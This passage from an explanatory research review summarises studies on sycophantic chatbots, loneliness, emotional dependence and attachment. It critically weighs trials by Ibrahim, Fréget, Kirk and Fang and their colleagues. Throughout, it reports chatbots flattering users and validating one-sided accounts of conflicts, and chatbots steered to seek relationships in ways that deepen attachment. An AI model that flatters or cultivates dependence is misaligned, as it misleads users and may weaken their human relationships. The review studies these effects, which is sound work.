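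Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several points of view without taking a side. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result makes it more likely that the condemning chatbot produced a good part of the difference in the live trial. The evidence that agreeable advice makes people more stubborn than balanced advice is therefore weaker than the *Science* paper suggests.

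### Three weeks of being understood

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the greater danger was long-term harm to relationships. A friend who disputes someone's account of a quarrel can undo a lot of bad advice, but only if that person still goes to her. The researchers ran five further studies, with 3,075 people in total.

They first asked 228 people with a personal problem what kinds of support mattered to them. People wanted far more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77, where d is the difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large). They also wanted more recognition of their strengths from a person (d = 0.64), but about as much information from either. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. These participants rated the sycophantic one higher on the two kinds of support that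 people had wanted more from someone close to them, emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but no higher on information.

After one such conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These results came from 592 people predicting a future conversation.

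The longest of the studies was a randomised trial in which 1,364 US adults either used one of three chatbots for three weeks or used none. The chatbots were sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Those who had one were due to hold 12 conversations about decisions of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group:

- preferred asking close friends and family over asking the chatbot by a smaller margin, with the gap 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale
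- reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7
- spent about as much time with other people

They felt more and more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

The researchers did not find several effects they had looked for. People in the sycophantic group were no less humble about their own opinions, and they did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, sycophantic chatbots had raised people's ratings of themselves against the average person. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people.

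The drop in satisfaction is the result most likely to worry people, but it is small, and both groups were fairly satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The comparison also depends on the neutral chatbot, which was unusual because a second step in its software removed validating language from each reply. It may therefore have been less supportive than most chatbots on the market and most friends. The difference between the groups can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people's friends seem worse or the neutral one made them seem better.

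Still, this was a randomised trial that tested advice over weeks instead of minutes. A chatbot that remembers its user for years might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the novelty wears off.

### Friends measured against a machine

People often blame social media for encouraging social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against others. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out a theory of it in 1954. A social media feed gives users an endless supply of people to compare themselves with, and those people are more likely to post about their holidays than their arguments. If users assume that these posts show normal life, their own lives look worse by comparison.

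The results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people make a different comparison, between their friends and a chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this smaller gap explains part of the lower satisfaction, because feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain it on its own.

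That explanation is plausible, but the calculation supports it less than it appears to. The gap depends on both how well people felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt other people did. People who feel misunderstood by their friends are likely to be less satisfied with seeing them, whatever they think of the chatbot. The gap would therefore correlate with satisfaction to some extent even if nobody had compared the chatbot with other people.

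If the explanation is right, the harm would also fall on different people than it does with social media. A woman who compares her kitchen with one on Instagram ends up dissatisfied with herself, while one who compares her sister with a chatbot ends up dissatisfied with her sister. The sister compares badly because she gets tired, wants to talk about her own week and remembers hearing the same complaints about the last three boyfriends. Hiding the number of likes on a post, or showing fewer perfect kitchens, wouldn't help with that.

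No study has directly tested whether chatbots or social media do more damage. The chatbot trials didn't include a group that scrolled through a social media feed, and an effect of 0.19 points is no reason to assume chatbots are worse.

### Do people want a chatbot that agrees?

People tend to say they want truthfulness from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which truthfulness came up more than any other value. What people choose in practice is less clear.

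In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disagreeing ones. In two of the trials, they were also about 13% more inclined to use the agreeing chatbot again. This isn't very surprising, since the disagreeing replies had told them they were in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

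People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants could judge how pleasant a chatbot was but not whether its advice worked. Nearly half of them chose a chatbot that didn't simply agree with them.

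People who prefer some agreement don't necessarily want more and more of it. Naveed and Fain gave people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. About 200 people used them to discuss policy questions, and about 200 others got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was instructed to stay respectful. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default.

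The default chatbot was already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger study, people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot lower than the standard one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. That difference is tiny, but a company would need to see the opposite result before adding more flattery.

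Neither of these studies involved quarrels, where people may want more comfort than they do over a tax bill. Together, the results suggest that companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots much more sycophantic than they are now. Companies may also have a reason not to make chatbots much less sycophantic, at least if they judge them by how people feel right after a conversation.

### Friction and comfort

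The psychologist Anat Perry defends awkward conversations in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Friction here means the effort of explaining oneself, the risk of being misunderstood and the discomfort of hearing an objection. Perry argues that people learn to live with each other partly by going through it. If the man who announced the pregnancy gets an angry call from his brother, he finds out how the day felt to someone else and may ask first next time. If a chatbot tells him he has nothing to feel guilty about, he might think the call unreasonable or not return it.

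This is a sensible worry, but so far the evidence for it is thin. Three weeks of sycophantic advice did not make people less humble or reduce the time they spent with others. Losing a social skill would probably take longer than that, so the trial can't rule it out. Friction also doesn't always teach anything, since a poster who reads that he is deluded may close the app.

Some people also hear far more criticism than approval, such as a woman whose husband tells her that every argument is her fault. On the repair scale used in the trials, agreeing more strongly that she should change certain aspects of herself would count as a good outcome. Cheng and colleagues excluded clear-cut cases such as physical abuse from their live trial, so this doesn't invalidate their results, but outside the trial, being "less willing to repair" isn't always a bad outcome. She may need someone to tell her that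 her reaction was reasonable, which isn't sycophancy if it's true.

Her husband could open the same app and describe himself as the victim, and his message might look much like hers. A chatbot that accepts every user's account will support both of them. If its developers train it to question one-sided accounts, it will question hers too. Her sister, who has watched the marriage for ten years, can judge much better.

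Not everyone has such a sister to turn to. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, and only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having looked for support anywhere else. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that a sycophantic chatbot affected people with weaker social ties differently, for better or worse, even though such people might be expected to benefit most from its affirmation. Participants felt better after individual conversations with the sycophantic chatbot, but at the end of the three weeks their general wellbeing was no higher than that of the other chatbot users.

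However, comforting someone may not require taking their side. Cheng and colleagues wrote some of their disagreeing replies in the voice of a close friend, who kindly tells the man that he was wrong this time and will handle it better next time. These replies left people about as willing to apologise as the cold ones did.

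## Loneliness and wellbeing: talking to a chatbot, scrolling a feed, texting a person

In the three-week advice trial, people who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. A much larger trial in France measured loneliness directly and found worse results. These results are compatible with the finding that people tend to say they feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot.

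### A month of personal conversations

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 people took part and that the AI group also saw less of friends and family in person, although they enjoyed the conversations.

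Prati and Senik (2026), in *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, found that the number of meals French people share with others is strongly correlated with their life satisfaction, depression and loneliness. People can probably count last week's dinners more reliably than rate their loneliness out of 10.

A trial this big can detect very small effects, so the rise in loneliness was not necessarily large. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile for loneliness. Fréget and colleagues stress that the effects were bad across every category of outcome, which makes a fluke less likely. But lonely people also tend to be less satisfied and more depressed, so these results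 are not independent.

The trial provides little evidence about sycophancy because the researchers did not vary how agreeable the chatbots were and never saw the conversations. In their plan, they raised the possibility that a chatbot would take people's side in conflicts and reinforce their grievances. Fréget told Osmonbekov that this might have happened "in some cases", along with rumination (going over one's problems without resolving them), but this was a guess that the trial did not test.

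Also, people talked because the researchers had told them to, which could have made them gloomier even if the chatbot's replies were faultless. For example, a woman who normally asks ChatGPT for recipes might have to find something personal to discuss every evening, and end up going back over an argument with her mother that she would otherwise have forgotten. In another four-week trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people told to discuss personal topics had emotional support conversations 43.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people who could talk about anything. Instructions like the French ones therefore produce a lot of conversations that most people would not have started.

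The control group in the French trial had no daily task, such as keeping a diary or calling a friend, so the harm might come from daily introspection rather than from AI. The trial is good evidence against advising the general public to confide in a chatbot as a cure for loneliness, but weaker evidence about people who already choose to.

### A student, a chatbot or a diary

A smaller Canadian trial did include a diary group. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another, randomly chosen first-year student. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

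404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted each other and by around 2% in each of the other groups. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The chatbot put students in a less negative mood than journaling did, but this had not made them less lonely two weeks later.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suspects the students missed having someone to be kind to. They were more likely to return support when texting a person, and she thinks giving support makes people feel they matter. Her explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. A fellow student can also help outside the conversation, perhaps by saving a seat in a lecture or knowing about a party. De Freitas (2026) points out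 in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, so they were not quite strangers.

All three groups used Discord, an app for group chat and messaging. The most effective treatment in the trial was therefore an ordinary use of online social technology, which is evidence against the view that social media only causes loneliness. A student could meet someone in the next building through Discord but not through Sam.

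The chatbot did not make the students lonelier, and UBC Psychology says the researchers warn against reading the trial as evidence of harm. But with about 100 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one the French trial could detect.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The analysis covered 155 people, enough to rule out a large effect in either direction but not a modest one. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group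 after one and two weeks, but not after three.

### Following people for a year

No trial has lasted long enough to show what years of chatbot use do. Surveys can follow people for longer, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused what.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. When people increased their use of chatbots for social purposes, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey, four months later. Feeling more isolated also predicted more chatbot use at the next survey.

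That result came from a single question about how isolated people felt. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the broader measure captures something more stable, almost part of a person's self-image, which a chatbot would be slow to change. She may be right, but a real effect on loneliness should ideally show up on both measures, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

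Folk told 404 Media that the effect was also small, and he cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could be behind it. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the researchers asked about events such as breakups and house moves. They could hardly have asked about every change that matters; a man whose closest colleague retires, for example, might gradually feel more isolated over the year and use both ChatGPT and Instagram more as a result. Only 979 of the 2,149 people in the study completed all four surveys.

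Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied a more committed group, users of Character.AI. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) surveyed 1,131 of them. People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall, but those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing and tended to have fewer close friends and relatives. The team's *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

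Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But they measured chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so it is unclear which changed first. For example, a woman whose best friend has emigrated will see less of people, feel worse and have more free evenings for a chatbot. Earlier chatbot use did not directly predict later wellbeing once they controlled for current use and initial wellbeing. The association through in-person time was also tiny. One standard deviation more intensive use went with about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing by this route.

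Loneliness among chatbot users can't be fully explained by chatbots replacing time with people. Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who use AI as emotional support, a friend or a partner have a more active social life than average and still feel lonely. Someone can socialise often without having anyone to confide in about a problem such as a divorce.

### Relief that doesn't add up

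The best evidence for short-term relief comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one of its experiments, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube, or sitting alone with no device or pet.

| 15 minutes of | People | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
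| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, who was a stranger from the same online panel. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. Another group talked to a chatbot that claimed to be human, and the participants who believed the claim also felt less lonely.

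A supportive reply seems to be what matters in the moment. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they believed it was human. This fits the advice trials, in which flattery changed people's judgements just as much when they thought a person had written it.

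People who talked to a chatbot every day for a week got relief each time, but it didn't build up from one day to the next. De Freitas calls it "acute rather than durable".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can coexist with the French results. Suppose a man's loneliness is usually 40 out of 100. An evening chat with a chatbot or dinner with a friend lowers it to 33 until morning, but his usual level rises by one point each time he misses a dinner. If he skips four dinners in a month to talk to the chatbot, he will feel seven points less lonely after each chat but end the month with a usual level of 44. A researcher who questions him right after a chat will find a benefit, while one who compares him at the end of the month with a man who kept going out will find harm.

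The chats might instead make him lonelier by keeping his mind on his problems, even if he never misses a dinner. The French trial is consistent with both explanations. The studies also compared the chatbot with different alternatives. In the 15-minute experiment these were YouTube, a stranger or an empty room, while in the French trial the alternative was whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

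There is some evidence of longer-lasting benefits. De Freitas describes a six-week trial he co-authored, in which college students with a wellness-oriented AI companion felt better, less lonely and more connected to their university than students without it. The developers built that app for wellbeing, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot, and the other students got nothing in its place. Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science reports an experiment in which people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation were more likely to then have it with the person concerned.

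Older people who live alone may have more to gain, since they spend less time with others that a chatbot could replace. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret by itself, because people often join such programmes when they feel especially lonely, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. Dunn, whose trial found no benefit for students, thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people.

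### Giving up Facebook, Instagram or AI

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of social media by paying people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

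Allcott and a larger team ran a bigger version before the 2020 presidential election, with more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Some people deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for one. In the six-week group, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a similar trial for chatbots, in which 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 did not. Those who gave it up became less lonely by comparison and interacted more with other people. They may also have become more satisfied with those interactions, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

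| What changed | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks | Wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations better |
| Gave up Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks | Emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better |
| Gave up Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks | Emotional state 0.041 standard deviations better |
| Gave up AI | Two weeks | Loneliness lower by 0.099 |
| Started daily personal chats with AI (Fréget and colleagues) | Four weeks | Lonelier, less satisfied and more depressed; the plan allowed for detecting about 0.06 standard deviations |

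If the 0.099 is also in standard deviations, as such figures usually are, giving up AI helped about as much as giving up Facebook. But its p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be almost nothing or twice the effect of giving up Facebook. The trials also measured different outcomes, since loneliness is only one part of wellbeing.

Companionship may not explain the AI result either. People in the trial gave up AI for work and entertainment as well as for company. A man who can no longer ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, and they may end up having lunch. He would then be less lonely for reasons unrelated to sycophancy or confiding in a machine.

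### Why stopping and starting are not mirror images

The French trial and the Facebook trials involved different people, so comparing their results doesn't show that adding a chatbot hurts about as much as removing Facebook helps. The people who deactivated Facebook were already using it, usually for years and in whatever way they liked, while the French trial included people who had never wanted to discuss their feelings with a chatbot. The 2018 Facebook trial also left out the most attached users, because it covered only people willing to quit for less than $102.

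Quitting Facebook also freed up an hour a day, whereas giving up a brief daily chat with a chatbot would free up perhaps ten minutes. A person who leaves Facebook may miss birthdays and invitations because her friends are still on it, though she would miss fewer if everyone left together. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses whatever comfort it gave her, but she doesn't lose contact with friends.

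Loneliness could also outlast its cause, as the political effects of X's ranked feed did. If confiding in a chatbot for two years has caused someone to lose touch with a friend, two weeks without the chatbot won't restore the friendship, so a trial of that length will understate the harm.

Evidence on people who started using social media would be a better match for the French trial. Some exists because Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that had just got Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. They report that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and their evidence pointed to unfavourable comparisons with other students as a cause. This was not a randomised trial, and Facebook then had no ranked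 feed of strangers' videos. But it suggests that starting to use social media can do about as much harm as stopping does good.

No trial appears to have assigned some people to weeks of chatbot use and others to weeks of social media. The closest comparison is the 15 minutes of YouTube, in which participants could browse and comment as well as watch. The chatbot's advantage was about 3.7 points out of 100, but the YouTube group had only 37 people, none of whom were looking at posts from friends. A proper trial would need to give people the same amount of time on each product and ask about loneliness both immediately afterwards and a month later, because the short-term and longer-term results could easily be opposite.

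### The argument about teenagers

Most of this evidence concerns adults, but the most heated debate about social media is over teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. But *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This means that a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average had wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations below average.

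Haidt and his allies reply that such figures combine social media with television and girls with boys, which hides a stronger link between social media and depression in girls. The 2020 deactivation trial gives them a little support, because the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to go mainly to women under 25, but that finding was exploratory and concerned adults.

Studies that follow the same children over time have reached different results on whether social media use leads to depression. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten and found that increases in a child's social media use came before increases in depressive symptoms, and not the other way round. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression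 a year later. A few short trials probably haven't settled the question for chatbots, since more than a decade of research hasn't settled it for social media and teenagers.

Haidt also argues that studies of individuals miss the main harm. If all of a girl's classmates socialise on Instagram, she is worse off whether she joins them or stays away, so comparing her with them won't reveal the harm. Chatbots can cause a similar problem, even though people don't need their classmates to use them too. If the girl's best friend starts taking her troubles to ChatGPT, the girl gets fewer phone calls, even if she has never used a chatbot. Every trial described here would have counted her as an unaffected non-user.

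## Dependence: wanting more of something that helps less

If chatting with a chatbot relieves loneliness only briefly, many people will probably stop within a few weeks. Others may continue, because people don't always give up things that have stopped helping them. Many smokers don't, and critics have said the same about social media users for years.

"Addiction" is a loose word for several things that researchers measure separately. Suppose a nurse opens ChatGPT on the bus home after every night shift.

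| Term | What it would mean for the nurse | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She opens the app when she sits down, whether or not she has anything to ask | They pay people to cut down for a while and see whether use stays lower once the payments stop |
| Problematic use | She keeps typing when she needs to sleep, and can't seem to stop | Questionnaires about compulsive use and its consequences |
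| Attachment | She misses the chatbot during a week without a signal | Ratings of sadness at parting, or whether people choose to say goodbye |
| Emotional reliance | She turns to it for comfort so much that she stops ringing her sister | Questionnaires about needing the chatbot, or automated searches of conversations |

Problematic use and emotional reliance involve harm by definition, but habit and attachment don't. Someone could talk to a chatbot on every bus ride for a year out of habit and hardly notice if the app disappeared. They could also be attached to it and miss it badly without being harmed, as people miss their dogs on holiday.

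Questionnaires and studies of online posts can both blur these differences. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed six signs of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates someone's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, leaves them distressed when they stop, conflicts with the rest of their life and draws them back after they try to quit. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for versions of these signs in 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. They linked AI romantic partners with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%), and AI coaches with disruption to daily life (25%). The worse result for coaches on disruption is surprising, since coaching sounds like the safer role. But "mood modification" includes any use of a chatbot to manage one's feelings, which can be harmless. Agarwal and colleagues also inferred the signs from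 posts and did not diagnose anyone.

### A volume control for friendliness

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from two trials with 3,534 British adults, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trials varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, talks about its feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows a friend's interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and keeps to the subject.

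Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They used these to find another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when software adds it to the model's own numbers at one of the layers:

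steered numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual when λ is 0. In the trials, λ ranged from −1, the coldest setting, to +1, the friendliest, with intermediate settings of −0.5 and +0.5. The model was Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download and modify.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be friendly because users can get a chatbot to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

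Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% with λ at −1.5 to 88.6% with λ at +1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. People who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trials can't show whether they became attached to the friendliness or the flattery.

### Four weeks of conversations

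In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or British politics, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

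| Outcome | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No detectable difference | No detectable change in the comparison |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | 10.3 points higher | Fell in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
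| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | 6.0 points higher | Rose in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference | Measured only at the start and end |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can crave the next bet while enjoying betting less. Kirk and colleagues think a mild version of this happened with the friendlier chatbots. Over the weeks, people found them less engaging and came to like the colder ones more, yet they became sadder about parting from the friendlier ones.

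The evidence for falling enjoyment is strong because it comes from more than 37,000 ratings. The evidence for growing attachment is weaker. It relies on one question a week, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid study that nearly all of them had enjoyed. Losing the pay might explain some of the rise over time, but it can't explain why people with friendlier chatbots were sadder, since everyone got the same pay. The difference in how fast sadness grew only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

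Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a "dependency" profile. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one. The figure was one extra person for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendlier chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a colder one. The main classification counted any upward slope in wanting and any downward slope in liking, however small, so the profile does not imply clinical dependence.

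In a final test that relied less on self-reported feelings, the researchers announced that they were shutting down the servers and offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44% did, with odds about twice as high as after a single session. Moderately friendly chatbots got the most goodbyes. The coldest chatbot also got a fair number, but nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Politeness presumably accounts for some goodbyes, but it doesn't easily explain why they were more common after a month.

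People felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot in the three-week advice trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but in this four-week study that feeling faded with every version of the chatbot. The two studies used different chatbots and topics, and people may tire more slowly of being told that a doubtful decision is a good one than of a chatbot's jokes. A four-week study of one model can't establish that people generally lose interest in agreeable chatbots.

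### The friendliest chatbot was not the hardest to leave

Attachment, engagement and people's interest in AI companions were all highest at λ = +0.5 and lower at +1. At full strength, the emotional displays and claims of human experiences seem to have put some people off. This resembles the finding that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than an ordinary one.

A company that wanted to maximise attachment would therefore make its chatbot much less gushing than critics tend to imagine. It might not have to change current models much. Kirk and colleagues used an AI model to score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, roughly halfway between an unsteered Llama and the setting that produced the most attachment. This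 comparison measures only how the models write, so it doesn't show that people became as attached to them as the trial would predict.

### No better off after a month

People felt slightly better right after talking to the friendlier chatbots than to the colder ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference faded over the month. The friendlier chatbots had no detectable effect on broader measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects.

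After a month, people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is consistent with the French trial, in which a month of personal conversations left people lonelier. But when Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, the personal group looked no worse and the political group looked better. They suggest that confiding in the chatbot was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That may be right, but they did not assign people to the two trials at random, and it is hard to see why four weeks of discussing government policy would improve emotional health.

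### What heavy use can and can't show

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

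The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported several differences between these groups. For example, people who spoke to the chatbot seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The early results compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the conditions affected that time. This weakness is common in studies of this kind. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while people with the expressive voice averaged 6.16. A typist who spends six minutes a day is therefore unusually keen for her group, while a voice user who does the same is typical. Comparing them loses the main benefit of random assignment, which is that the groups contain similar people.

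The revision kept the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. In the March analysis, they were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after accounting for their earlier scores on each measure.

As with the year-long surveys of loneliness, this can't show whether heavy use caused the harm, because nobody assigned people to be heavy users. A breakup in the second week could make a man both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT, and adjusting for his loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for that. Dependence might lead to heavier use as well as result from it. Fang was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

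Design may still matter, even though the trial found no differences between conditions. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 109 people, and the versions of ChatGPT differed less from each other than Llama did at opposite ends of the steering scale. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Early in the trial, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a related study, quoted in Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*, OpenAI found that emotionally expressive conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group of heavy voice users. A trial of ordinary adults would include few people like that.

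### How many people rely on ChatGPT emotionally?

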